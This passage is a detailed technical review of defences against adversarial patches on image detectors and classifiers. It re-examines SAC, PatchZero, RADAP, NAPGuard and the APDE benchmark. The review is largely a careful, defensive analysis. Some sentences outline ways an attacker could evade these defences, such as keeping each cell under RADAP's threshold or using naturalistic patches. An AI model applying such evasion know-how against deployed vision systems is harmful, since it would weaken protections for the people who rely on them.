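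SAC's developers published the results as a plot without a table of values. They describe SAC in the text as strongly robust to all five shapes, but the plot's caption names only rectangles, circles and ellipses. They don't explain the difference.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the segmenter. As the worked cases showed, completion can cover a whole circle because the accepted squares extend beyond it, but it covers less of a pointed shape. If the segmenter finds all of an equilateral triangle of 10,000 pixels with a horizontal base, then under the published equations completion accepts 100-pixel squares at step 2, and the completed mask leaves out about a tenth of the triangle, at its three corners. Only the segmenter's raw output can cover those corners. Liu and colleagues do not report a test of the same shapes without completion, which would have shown how well the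 segmenter follows an unfamiliar outline.

PatchZero comes closer to such a test because no step after segmentation relies on the patch being square. Xu and colleagues trained one version only on square patches and tested it on Dynamic APRICOT, a dataset with diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches. A PGD attack lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 27.33% to 0%. With PatchZero, mAP under the same attack was 20.67%, about three quarters of the original score. PatchZero did not lower mAP on images without a patch.

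This is fairly good evidence that a segmenter trained on squares can find patches with other simple outlines. Separate scores for each shape and a comparison with the true masks would make it stronger. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether this attack was adaptive. They attribute the result to PatchZero labeling each pixel individually, but, as with SAC, a network that does this could still rely on the edges and corners of squares.

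Each patch in both tests is a single compact piece, which is not a very demanding shape. A long thin strip, a ring or several separate pieces would be harder for both the segmenter and square completion to handle.

### Fainter patches and other attack algorithms

An attacker can also try to evade the segmenter by making the patch fainter. On xView, Liu and colleagues lowered the attack budget $\epsilon$ from 1 to as little as 0.1 without retraining the segmenter. They report that the mAP of the detector with SAC fell as the patches became fainter but stayed well above that of the undefended detector. They suggest training with a smaller $\epsilon$ if faint patches are a concern.

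Their attack in this test was less thorough than in the size tests. It took 200 steps of $\epsilon/200$, so a pixel value could move a total of $\epsilon$, which equals the budget, while the steps in the size tests added up to twice the budget. The search for faint patches therefore had less room to reverse a bad early move, and a longer search might have found more damaging ones.

Liu and colleagues then changed the attack algorithm. One alternative was DPatch, the early attack on object detectors. The other was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which differs from PGD in that each step also uses the gradients of earlier steps. If $\nabla^t$ is the current gradient, MIM keeps a running direction

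$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla^t}{\|\nabla^t\|_1}$$

and moves each colour value according to the sign of $g^{t+1}$. Liu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1, so older gradients never fade. Both attacks were adaptive.

| Dataset and attack | Sides of patches (pixels) | No defence | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, DPatch | 75 / 100 / 125 | 33.6 / 29.1 / 25.0 | 45.3 / 44.1 / 42.1 |
| COCO, MIM | 75 / 100 / 125 | 20.1 / 14.2 / 10.5 | 42.2 / 43.5 / 40.0 |
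| xView, DPatch | 50 / 75 / 100 | 16.0 / 13.4 / 11.1 | 25.3 / 22.7 / 21.8 |
| xView, MIM | 50 / 75 / 100 | 8.3 / 7.3 / 6.5 | 24.7 / 23.0 / 22.1 |

SAC scores nearly the same under MIM and DPatch as under PGD, but neither attack is a hard test of generalization. MIM is a small modification of PGD and damages the undefended detector almost exactly as much. DPatch is much weaker here, leaving the undefended detector with about twice the mAP on COCO that it has under PGD. Both attacks follow gradients and produce noise-like patches, as PGD does.

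The segmenter also worked against patches made for another detector. Liu and colleagues put SAC in front of SSD, which predicts boxes in a single pass, without retraining the segmenter. SSD scored 44.5% on clean COCO images. MIM patches of 100×100 pixels reduced this to 10.4%, and SAC raised it to 38.5%.

PatchZero's developers, Xu and colleagues, made a more informative comparison between attack algorithms. They trained three segmenters, each on patches from one attack, and tested each against all three attacks: PGD, AutoPGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and Carlini-Wagner, which minimizes the change needed to fool the model. The table gives an ImageNet classifier's accuracy in percent. Without a patch, it was about 81.6%.

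| Segmenter trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on AutoPGD | Tested on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.07 | 80.18 | 71.67 |
| AutoPGD | 81.07 | 81.13 | 66.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 80.71 | 80.72 | 77.41 |

How well a segmenter generalizes depends strongly on which attack it was trained on. One trained on Carlini-Wagner patches loses less than half a point of accuracy on the other two attacks. But one trained on AutoPGD patches scores 10 points lower on Carlini-Wagner patches than the segmenter trained on that attack. The undefended classifier scored 49.57% under Carlini-Wagner in the main tests, so the AutoPGD-trained segmenter recovers only a little over half of the accuracy lost to the attack.

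Xu and colleagues think this is because PGD and AutoPGD patches stand out from natural images more than Carlini-Wagner patches do, and a segmenter that can find subtle patches will also find obvious ones. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. In the main tests, the AutoPGD patches had a budget of 0.3 and the PGD patches a budget of 1. If the same budgets apply here, the segmenter trained on the fainter AutoPGD patches did worse on Carlini-Wagner patches than the one trained on PGD patches. We would expect the opposite if visibility were the only factor.

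All nine scores come from attacks that were not designed to evade the segmenter, so deliberate evasion does not explain the 10-point loss. Xu and colleagues also show PatchZero missing a patch whose texture resembled the background.

### Does the worst-case attack already cover other appearances?

SAC's tests arguably cover far more than the patches that Liu and colleagues tried. They point out that an attacker who designs a new patch for each image and position is stronger than one who must use the same patch everywhere. With $\epsilon = 1$, this attacker can also fill the square with any picture, including an ordinary photograph. If the attack always found the most damaging patch, SAC's 44.0% on COCO would be a lower limit for all 100×100 patches at those positions.

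The argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful. PGD tends to end at a working pattern close to its starting point, and the results look like noise. We have no reason to think that the search ever gets close to a smooth, natural-looking patch, even if such a patch would get past the segmenter and fool the detector. To find out how SAC handles naturalistic patches, someone has to make some and test SAC on them.

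### Photographs of printed patches

Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on photographs from *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of over 1,000 images of printed patches in real scenes. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object of one chosen class where there is none. The patches target ten classes and were designed against three detectors trained on COCO.

APRICOT came with boxes around the patches but no pixel masks. Liu and colleagues had three annotators draw the masks and published them as APRICOT-Mask. They then used 873 photographs of 54 patches to train a new segmenter, keeping 131 of those photographs for validation. They tested it on 138 photographs of six other patches.

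The test therefore measures whether the segmenter finds new printed patches from the same collection, not whether a segmenter trained on digital squares can find printed patches. The new segmenter was also a larger network and learned from photographs taken from many angles and in varied lighting.

An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the patch's target class at the patch. SAC reduced the number of photographs with successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). Local gradient smoothing, an older defence that smooths regions with abrupt changes in brightness, left 7 successes, and JPEG compression left all 11.

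Only eleven attacks succeeded before SAC was applied. If SAC stopped eight of them and caused no new ones, a change this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 128 times. SAC therefore probably helped, but how much is uncertain. On their own, 3 successes in 138 photographs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 6%. SAC and gradient smoothing differ by four photographs, which could easily be chance.

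Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat the 138 photographs as independent. The photographs show only six patches, with about 23 photographs of each. If most of the 11 successes came from one or two patches, the result is evidence about only those patches.

Even without SAC, the patch failed against the detector in 127 of the 138 photographs, so the success rate doesn't show whether SAC found the patch in those. Mask IoU would have measured this in all 138, but Liu and colleagues report only the success rate. The test also couldn't be adaptive, because the patches were made before SAC.

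### Training on varied outlines

Varying the outline of the training patches could keep a segmenter from relying on it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), a different group from SAC's developers, did this in *RADAP* for face recognition, where an attacker may wear the patch as glasses or a face mask.

RADAP generates its training outlines at random. It starts with an array $Z$ of random complex numbers, one for each spatial frequency, and divides each by a power of its frequency $f$:

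$$\tilde Z_{ij} = \frac{Z_{ij}}{f_{ij}^{\,\delta}}.$$

The division weakens high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and leaves broad, smooth variation. An inverse Fourier transform turns $\tilde Z$ into a cloud-like greyscale image. The brightest pixels become the patch region, whose share of the image is drawn at random between 2% and 30%. The region can have a curved, irregular outline and may consist of several pieces. PGD fills it with an adversarial pattern, and the number of steps ranges from 1 to 1,000 so that the patterns vary too.

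RADAP's loss function also puts more weight on edges:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta(\nabla_M)_{ij}}\Big(M_{ij}\log\hat M_{ij} + (1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\Big).$$

Here $\nabla_M$ measures how sharply the true mask changes at a pixel. By the published formula, it is 0 away from the patch's edge and 4 along a straight horizontal or vertical edge. With $\beta = 1$, a pixel on such an edge counts $e^4 \approx 55$ times as much as a pixel away from the edge.

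The next table gives recognition accuracy in percent on 112×112 face images under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy on clean images was 94%. The last column includes a further step, described below.

| Patch region | No defence | True mask | RADAP's segmenter | RADAP's segmenter, adaptive attack | With cell filling, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.00 | 91.42 | 91.39 | 16.45 | 82.85 |
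| Sticker | 0.32 | 92.56 | 92.55 | 71.90 | 91.15 |
| Respirator | 0.00 | 87.46 | 87.46 | 4.61 | 81.81 |
| Random rectangles | 17.22 | 92.12 | 92.11 | 61.38 | 89.76 |
| Random Fourier outlines | 6.40 | 78.90 | 78.86 | 26.40 | 69.75 |

When the attacker did not target the segmenter, the segmenter's masks were practically as good as the true masks. This was also the case for patches shaped like glasses, a thin and complicated shape that was not in the training set. Liu, Shen and colleagues also count the Fourier outlines as unseen shapes, but these come from the same random process as the training patches. The segmenter was trained only on PGD patches, but using three other attack algorithms changed the accuracy on glasses by less than two points.

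Putting more weight on edges in the loss gave a segmenter trained only on rectangles most of the benefit of training on varied outlines. Liu, Shen and colleagues also trained segmenters on random rectangles and tested them on the Fourier outlines. With the ordinary loss, the rectangle-trained segmenter scored 65.87%, against 78.76% for the one trained on Fourier outlines. With the edge-weighted loss, the scores were 77.57% and 78.86%. The choice of training outline made almost no difference for stickers and random rectangles. All of these comparisons used ordinary attacks.

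Under adaptive attack, RADAP's segmenter failed on most of the shapes, and accuracy fell to 16.45% with glasses and 4.61% with a respirator. The segmenter had not been through anything like SAC's self adversarial training. The result fits SAC's ablation, in which the segmenter gave little protection on COCO until it was trained on patches aimed at it. Training on many shapes does not seem to substitute for training on such patches.

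RADAP relies on a different kind of shape completion to resist adaptive attacks. It divides the image into an 8×8 grid of cells, each 14 pixels wide. If the segmenter marks more than 14 of a cell's 196 pixels, RADAP masks the whole cell. Otherwise it leaves the whole cell unmasked. The rule makes no assumption about the patch's shape, so it works for glasses-shaped patches and for patches in several separate pieces. But it also masks clean pixels around the patch, which lowered accuracy on the glasses from 91.39% to 84.72% under ordinary attack.

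With this step, accuracy under adaptive attack stayed between 69.75% and 91.15%. These figures may overstate RADAP's robustness. Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a smooth substitute for the segmenter's threshold, which gives the attacker a gradient, but they describe no substitute for the rule that fills or clears the cells. If the attack had no useful gradient through that rule, it was weaker than it could have been. An attacker who keeps every cell to 14 or fewer marked pixels would leave RADAP with an empty mask.

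Liu, Shen and colleagues also ran SAC on the same faces. It scored 90.66% on stickers and 88.98% on random rectangles, but only 30.76% on glasses and 21.83% on the Fourier outlines. Training on rectangles cannot fully explain the low scores, since a rectangle-trained segmenter without square completion scored 78.55% on glasses. Square completion is a more likely cause. Liu, Shen and colleagues say it causes SAC's failures on patches with several pieces, and glasses pose the same problem if no candidate square contains more than half of the marked pixels. But the union with the segmenter's raw output should have covered whatever the segmenter found, and they do not say whether they used that union or how they trained SAC's segmenter for faces.

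## Tests by other research groups

Most patches in the developers' tests resembled the ones their segmenters had trained on. Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark with far more varied patches and tested eleven defences from other groups on it. SAC protected person detection much less well there than in Liu and colleagues' tests, and it did almost nothing against patches that look like ordinary pictures.

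### How the APDE benchmark works

For the APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation) benchmark, Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of people from COCO and the pedestrian dataset INRIA-Person, and resized or padded them to 416×416 pixels. For hiding attacks, they attached the patch to every labeled person in the photograph. With 94 patches, this gave 94,000 images.

The patches come from 13 attack methods and target 11 object detectors, from YOLOv2 to a transformer called Deformable DETR. Zheng and colleagues used eight of the methods against every detector, producing 88 patches. The other five methods produced six patches, all made against YOLOv2 or YOLOv3. In the main tests, each patch attacks the detector it was optimized against, but it was not optimized to evade the defence.

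Three of the defences learned to find patches from examples:

- SAC ran with its published weights, so its segmenter had trained only on 100×100 squares made with PGD.
- Ad-YOLO is a YOLOv2 detector with an extra class for patches.
- NAPGuard is a detector designed to find naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues trained it on GAP, an earlier collection with 25 types of patch in 9,266 images.

Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard draw boxes instead of labeling pixels, so they are not strictly patch segmenters, but they must also recognize patches that differ from their training examples. Zheng and colleagues do not say which attack methods GAP shares with their benchmark, so some of the test patches may have resembled NAPGuard's training examples.

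### The average gain is probably overstated

Without a defence, the average AP@0.5 for persons under attack was 30.74%. SAC raised it to 60.88%, Ad-YOLO to 63.12% and NAPGuard to 75.94%. On clean images, the average was 92.70%, and none of the three changed it by more than 0.02 points.

On each of the five attacks for which Zheng and colleagues give separate results, SAC gained much less than the 30 points these figures suggest. The table shows AP@0.5 for persons, with the pooled mask IoU in brackets, both in percent.

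| Attack | Appearance | No defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Noise-like | 36.57 | 48.79 (21.22) | 56.30 (22.39) | 79.21 (77.18) |
| TC-EGA | Repeating texture | 44.41 | 58.75 (31.84) | 64.32 (35.90) | 68.20 (49.23) |
| AdvPatch | Noise-like | 33.89 | 52.37 (20.92) | 57.34 (17.85) | 74.36 (65.18) |
| GNAP | Dog | 73.48 | 73.47 (0.07) | 75.48 (4.61) | 81.26 (10.59) |
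| DM-NAP | Pomeranian | 71.23 | 71.42 (1.32) | 72.16 (1.84) | 74.01 (35.01) |

The overall averages appear to cover the eight attacks used against every detector. If the separate results cover the same detectors, the two sets of undefended scores are inconsistent, because eight scores averaging 30.74 total about 246, but the five in the table already total about 260.

The scores after defence are consistent, with SAC averaging 60.96% over the five attacks and 60.88% overall, and NAPGuard averaging 75.41% and 75.94%. The inconsistency is therefore probably in the undefended average of 30.74%, which may cover only some of the stronger attacks. Over the five attacks in the table, the average gain is about 9 points for SAC, 13 for Ad-YOLO and 23 for NAPGuard.

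The averages also leave out some of the most damaging patches. SAC's lowest score in its overall results is 20.62%, but it scored 4.17% against a patch called AdvCloak in a separate test.

### Noise-like and naturalistic patches

SAC gained 12 to 18 points on T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch. Its segmenter therefore detected something in patches from attack methods absent from its training, even though these patches are smoother than PGD noise and each has to work on many images. But its masks were poor and probably left more than two thirds of the patch area visible, since a mask's IoU is roughly the share of the patch it covers when it marks few pixels outside the patch.

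If the clean average of 92.70% applies to these tests, SAC recovered 22% to 31% of the AP lost to the three attacks. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on COCO, it recovered at least 75%. Some of the loss from the three attacks is unavoidable because the patch sits on the person, and blanking it leaves a black block there. But the black block cannot be the main reason for SAC's low score on T-SEA, because NAPGuard recovered 76% of the loss from the same attack.

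SAC gained nothing on the naturalistic patches. GNAP uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic pictures, and searches its outputs for a dog that also fools the detector. DM-NAP searches in the same way with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Against GNAP, the pooled mask IoU was 0.07%, or 7 pixels of overlap for every 10,000 in the combined area of the patches and masks. Shape completion cannot repair such a mask because almost none of the patch was detected.

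PAD, a defence that needs no patch examples, raised AP to 83.15% on GNAP and 84.59% on DM-NAP, so at least 10 and 13 points were recoverable. SAC recovered at most 0.19 points. Its small gain therefore can't be explained by the patches lowering AP only by covering part of the person.

The naturalistic patches also did much less damage when there was no defence. AP stayed above 71% under GNAP and DM-NAP but fell below 45% under the other three attacks. A patch that has to look like a dog gives the attacker fewer ways to fool the detector. In this benchmark, an attacker who knows that SAC is in use would still do better with T-SEA than with GNAP. T-SEA leaves AP at 48.79% even after SAC has blanked part of the patch, while GNAP, which SAC misses completely, leaves it at 73.47%. SAC's failure to find naturalistic patches would matter more if they could do as much damage as noise-like ones.

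NAPGuard was designed to defend against naturalistic patches, but it gained only 8 points on GNAP and 3 on DM-NAP. A natural appearance is not the only difficulty. On YOLOv2, NAPGuard's lowest AP was 47.48% under TC-EGA, whose texture doesn't look like an ordinary picture, compared with 55.92% under DM-NAP and 72.87% under T-SEA. Zheng and colleagues attribute such failures to how far a patch lies from the training examples, and their retraining experiments test this explanation more directly.

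### A second comparison with more damaging naturalistic patches

In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues tested SAC on naturalistic patches that did as much damage as optimized noise. They placed patches on people in INRIA-Person photographs and measured mAP at 50% overlap. Each entry below gives the score without a defence, then with SAC. OBJ and CLS are conventional optimized patches.

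Patches I to VI are naturalistic (labelled P1 to P6 in the original), Flower shows a flower, Ivysaur shows a cartoon character, and Texture is a repeating pattern.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8n | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 57.9 → 81.8 | 56.7 → 81.9 | 76.3 → 83.8 |
| CLS | 70.6 → 86.2 | 75.3 → 87.0 | 84.2 → 88.1 |
| I | 66.4 → 68.1 | 68.5 → 69.9 | 79.9 → 80.9 |
| II | 74.9 → 74.9 | 50.9 → 51.0 | 80.7 → 80.7 |
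| III | 56.4 → 56.3 | 51.8 → 51.8 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| IV | 74.9 → 79.7 | 65.8 → 78.2 | 82.0 → 83.5 |
| V | 67.0 → 67.5 | 51.6 → 53.5 | 74.2 → 74.6 |
| VI | 51.6 → 52.2 | 50.1 → 51.0 | 77.9 → 78.2 |
| Flower | 79.7 → 80.6 | 94.2 → 94.1 | 90.8 → 90.4 |
| Ivysaur | 87.2 → 87.5 | 87.9 → 87.9 | 86.7 → 86.9 |
| Texture | 77.7 → 83.0 | 84.9 → 89.3 | 83.1 → 84.3 |

On Faster R-CNN, SAC recovered about 60% of the mAP lost to OBJ. Against the eight naturalistic patches, it changed mAP by less than two points in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions involve patch IV, where SAC raised mAP by 12.4 points with YOLOv8n and 4.8 with Faster R-CNN. The segmenter can therefore sometimes detect a natural-looking patch, though Jing and colleagues do not explain why patch IV differs from the others.

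In this test, the naturalistic patch VI does more damage than OBJ, with or without SAC. It lowers Faster R-CNN's mAP to 51.6% without a defence, and SAC raises that only to 52.2%. Under OBJ, mAP with SAC is 81.8%. Naturalistic patches therefore don't always do as little damage as GNAP and DM-NAP did in the APDE benchmark.

Jing and colleagues also measured patch recall, the share of patches that are at least half covered by the mask. SAC's recall was 0.43% for Ivysaur, 4.11% for the flower and 1.33% for patch I. Only 3% to 7% of the pixels it marked were wrong. SAC mostly left the patches unmarked, rather than marking the wrong parts of the scene.

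With the flower, SAC often marked only a small part of the patch. Its masks had an average per-image precision of 57.93%, where precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to a patch. If Jing and colleagues counted an empty mask as zero precision, SAC must have marked some patch pixels in at least 58% of the images. Yet the average mask IoU was only 3.26%. These masks may be the compact fragments that square completion cannot repair.

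Recall was much higher for noise patches. In a further test on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Jing and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel, using noise patches of 150×300 and 300×600 pixels. SAC found all of them. Unless they shrank the images first, the segmenter must have found the larger patches without help from completion, because marking even half of a 300×600 patch gives more marked pixels than any candidate square can accommodate. These rectangles are many times larger than the squares the segmenter was trained on.

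Jing and colleagues ran SAC as a competitor to their own defence, SATED, and gave few details of how they set it up. But they had no obvious reason to weaken SAC only on naturalistic patches, and the APDE benchmark shows the same contrast.

### Different outlines

Zheng and colleagues also compared patches with five kinds of outline. The scores are AP@0.5 for persons after defence, in percent.

| Patch | Outline | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
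|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Square | 48.89 | 67.21 | 78.54 |
| AdvCloak | Rectangle | 4.17 | 18.29 | 52.21 |
| AdvSticker | Circle | 40.42 | 61.35 | 75.49 |
| UPC | Dog | 52.36 | 69.38 | 74.09 |
| LAPs | Cartoon figures | 54.20 | 64.54 | 77.36 |

SAC scored higher on patches shaped like dogs and cartoon figures than on square ones, but this does not show that it finds them more easily. Each shape comes from a different attack method, so the patches also differ in texture and strength. The comparison also lacks scores without a defence, so it does not show how much SAC helped. On the cartoon patches, for example, SAC contributed nothing if AP was already 54% without it, but a great deal if AP was 10%.

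The very low score on AdvCloak probably has little to do with its rectangular outline. All nine defences scored lowest on AdvCloak, including those that never trained on patches. SAC also rarely makes detection much worse, so AdvCloak by itself probably lowers AP to around 4%, much lower than T-SEA does. People could still be detected despite the patch, since NutNet, which learns only from clean images, reached 64.14%.

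AdvCloak was optimized to keep working when worn, using random distortions that imitate the bending of cloth. AdvTshirt, another clothing attack, uses similar distortions and was also hard for these defences: SAC scored 34.27%, Ad-YOLO 8.19% and NAPGuard 50.21%. The distortions may produce patterns unlike those in the training sets, but without undefended scores we cannot separate this effect from the strength of the attacks.

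Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard does worse on irregular outlines because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. Their scores don't fit this explanation well, because compared with its score on the square, NAPGuard lost between 1 and 4.5 points on the three irregular outlines but 26 on the rectangle. A rectangular box can also cover the whole of a circular or dog-shaped patch, though it blanks some of the surroundings too, which may explain a small loss.

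The caption to these results is almost certainly wrong in stating that a lower AP means a better defence. That is correct for appearing attacks, which make a detector report people who aren't there, but with hiding attacks a lower AP means that the detector missed more people. Zheng and colleagues also call PAD and NutNet robust in this test, and these two have the highest scores.

Zheng and colleagues set the circular patch's target class to "person", which would normally encourage a detector to report people. It is therefore unclear how well AP on photographs full of real people measures the attack's success.

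SAC did well in Liu and colleagues' own shape test. That test is better evidence about shape alone than the APDE scores, which do not refute its result.

### Larger patches are easier to find but do more damage

When Zheng and colleagues grouped patches by size, the defences generally found larger patches more accurately, but AP after defence was still lower for larger patches.

These two trends are compatible. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels, so whatever the defence misses can do more harm. Blanking a larger patch also hides more of the scene, as in SAC's own size tests. The two effects can't be separated because there are no scores with the true masks.

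The three patch-trained defences, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, all seem to be weak on small patches. Their pooled mask IoU was higher than their average IoU over individual images, as happens when a defence finds large patches but misses small ones. Zheng and colleagues also describe SAC's masks as small and mostly inside the patch, whereas some other defences mark large parts of the background.

One possible reason is that SAC's segmenter was trained only on 100-pixel squares in 500×500 images, while a patch on a distant pedestrian may be only 20 pixels wide. Such a patch is smaller than the smallest candidate square in shape completion. A 25-pixel candidate can still cover it, but only if the segmenter responds to enough of the patch.

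### Several patches in one image

The APDE benchmark puts a patch on every person, while SAC's developers used one patch per image. Having several patches in an image might disable square completion, because an accepted square has to contain more than half of all marked pixels.

Suppose three people stand far apart and wear square patches with sides of 60, 50 and 40 pixels. If the segmenter finds all three patches completely, it marks 7,700 pixels. The largest patch has 3,600 of them, or 47%, so completion accepts no square. If the person with the 50-pixel patch is absent, the largest patch has 69% of the marked pixels. Completion then accepts 75-pixel squares around it at step 4 and ignores the other patch.

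This is an inference from the published equations. Zheng and colleagues did not test it by running SAC with and without completion, but they did test one, two and three patches made with T-SEA. The table gives AP@0.5 for persons, in percent.

| Detector | Patches | No defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 32.20 | 61.92 | 71.08 | 87.37 |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 29.83 | 58.51 | 67.42 | 85.23 |
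| YOLOv3 | 3 | 27.14 | 57.33 | 63.84 | 83.10 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 43.67 | 67.35 | 73.07 | 85.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 41.04 | 65.62 | 69.34 | 84.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3 | 36.52 | 61.39 | 65.70 | 81.35 |

AP fell by about the same amount with and without SAC as the number of patches rose. SAC raised AP on YOLOv3 by 29.7 points with one patch and 30.2 with three, and on Faster R-CNN by 23.7 and 24.9. If the extra patches did disable completion, the effect was too small to show in these scores.

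The union with the segmenter's raw output could explain this, because without it the gain should have dropped sharply whenever completion returned an empty mask. The released code may also differ from the equations.

Losing completion might matter more against an adaptive attacker, who can cause gaps in the segmenter's output, but Zheng and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks with different numbers of patches.

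### Patches that make people appear

Most of the benchmark consists of hiding attacks, but Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack. They optimized a patch to make YOLOv2 detect a person and pasted it at random positions into photographs without people. The patches were 30 to 80 pixels long, which is within the range of SAC's candidate squares. For this attack, a lower AP for persons means a better defence.

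SAC lowered AP from 35.43% to 18.23% on YOLOv2 and from 10.59% to 6.20% on Faster R-CNN, but AP rose from 23.36% to 24.07% on YOLOv3 and from 2.99% to 7.01% on SSD. NAPGuard lowered AP to about 1% or less on all six detectors tested.

Ad-YOLO gave essentially no protection and made the result worse on five of the six detectors. Zheng and colleagues explain that Ad-YOLO is a YOLOv2 model that detects people as well as patches, so the attack makes it label the patch a person. A defence built on the model the attacker targeted can inherit that model's weakness. SAC avoids this problem by using a separate segmenter, but its uneven results show that it did not reliably find the patch.

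### Printed patches

In a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone. They varied the distance from 3 to 9 metres, the brightness over five levels and the viewing angle from −90° to 90°. The attacks weakened with distance. The defences did better in brighter light. They did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

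Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences that do well on digital images generally do well on printed patches too, and they show an example of NAPGuard removing one. The test is less informative about unseen patches. It has only 18 frames per type of patch on average, too few to cover every combination of distance, brightness and angle. The published results also do not separate naturalistic patches from noise-like ones, so a defence could do well overall but miss every naturalistic patch.

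Liu and colleagues trained a new segmenter to test SAC on the APRICOT photographs, but did not report results without this special training. Jing and colleagues did, and found that SAC reduced the attack success rate only from 7.97% to 6.31%. On 138 photographs, that is about two fewer successful attacks than with no defence, a difference that could easily be chance.

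## Retraining segmenters on more varied patches

SAC's published segmenter missed naturalistic patches almost completely and marked only part of many others. If its narrow training set caused this, the same network should do better after training on more varied patches. Zheng and colleagues tried this with SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, and all three improved, even on attack methods left out of training. SAC's gains on those methods are very large, but they come from three patches, and the new training images differed from the old ones in more than patch variety.

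### The APDE experiment

Zheng and colleagues divided the 94,000 images of their benchmark into 56,400 for training and 37,600 for testing. According to their supplement, they kept three attack methods out of training: the clothing attacks AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, and the appearing attack. That left 90 of the 94 patch types. The table gives AP@0.5 for persons, in percent, before and after retraining.

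| Attack | In training? | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Yes | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| TC-EGA | Yes | 58.16 → 71.36 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 68.51 → 85.30 |
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.53 → 73.29 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 78.45 → 85.10 |
| GNAP | Yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
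| AdvTshirt | No | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

For the five attacks in training, the test probably used the same patches in other photographs. Each type of patch has 1,000 images, and 56,400 is not a multiple of 1,000, so at least one type must appear in both the training and test sets. Most likely, 600 images of each type were used for training and 400 for testing. The higher scores on GNAP and DM-NAP therefore show that SAC can learn to find naturalistic patches it has been trained on, but they are not evidence that it would find new ones.

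Even with this help, SAC reached only about 77% on GNAP and DM-NAP. PAD, which is not trained on patch examples, scored 83% and 85% on them in the benchmark's main test. The comparison is rough because scores for the same unretrained defence differ between the two tests, by as much as 10 points for Ad-YOLO on T-SEA.

The two held-out attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, test whether the retrained SAC generalizes. It defended about as well against AdvCloak as against T-SEA, which was in its training set. On AdvTshirt, retraining closed about 63% of the gap between SAC's old AP and the 82.19% that the target detector, YOLOv2, reaches on clean images. Zheng and colleagues also show an example in which the retrained SAC covers an AdvTshirt patch more completely. They don't report mask IoU or clean-image AP for the retrained SAC, so we can't tell whether it also marks more of the background.

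### What the average of 15 points contains

Zheng and colleagues summarize the experiment as an improvement of 15.09 points, which is the mean of all 21 changes in the table. The 15 changes on attacks seen in training average 9.63 points, and the six on held-out attacks average 28.73.

Retraining raised the average AP from 28% to 57% on the held-out attacks and from 68% to 78% on the others. The gain was larger on the held-out attacks because they left more room for improvement. They were still much harder after retraining, mainly because of Ad-YOLO. The overall mean gain also depends heavily on SAC's gain of 67 points on AdvCloak, without which it would be 12.5 points.

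The six held-out results come from only three patches. Zheng and colleagues made two AdvCloak patches, one against YOLOv2 and one against YOLOv3, and one AdvTshirt patch against YOLOv2. The training set contained eight other hiding patches made against each of these two detectors. If patches that exploit the same detector tend to look alike, the held-out patches resembled the training patches more than their different attack names suggest. Neither AdvCloak nor AdvTshirt is a naturalistic attack. Zheng and colleagues also held out a third method, the appearing attack, but publish no scores for it after retraining.

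More varied data is not always enough, since Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points on AdvCloak. This may be partly because Ad-YOLO has to detect ordinary objects as well as patches. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained two YOLOv5 detectors on practically the same patched images. One detected only patches, while the other followed Ad-YOLO's design and also detected 80 ordinary classes. The patch-only detector reached an AP of 59.94% on AdvCloak patches, against 10.29% for the other.

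### Size, variety or resemblance to the test

Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defences on two older collections, GAP and APRICOT, which consists of photographs of printed patches. They report no retrained score for NAPGuard on GAP, because GAP is NAPGuard's own training set, and no result for SAC on APRICOT.

| Test attack | Training set | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | Original | 4.17 | 18.29 | 52.21 |
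| AdvCloak | APRICOT | – | 14.43 | 43.85 |
| AdvCloak | GAP | 63.19 | 21.04 | – |
| AdvCloak | APDE | 71.29 | 22.36 | 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | Original | 34.27 | 8.19 | 50.21 |
| AdvTshirt | APRICOT | – | 17.31 | 41.27 |
| AdvTshirt | GAP | 45.06 | 29.83 | – |
| AdvTshirt | APDE | 64.47 | 37.53 | 70.89 |

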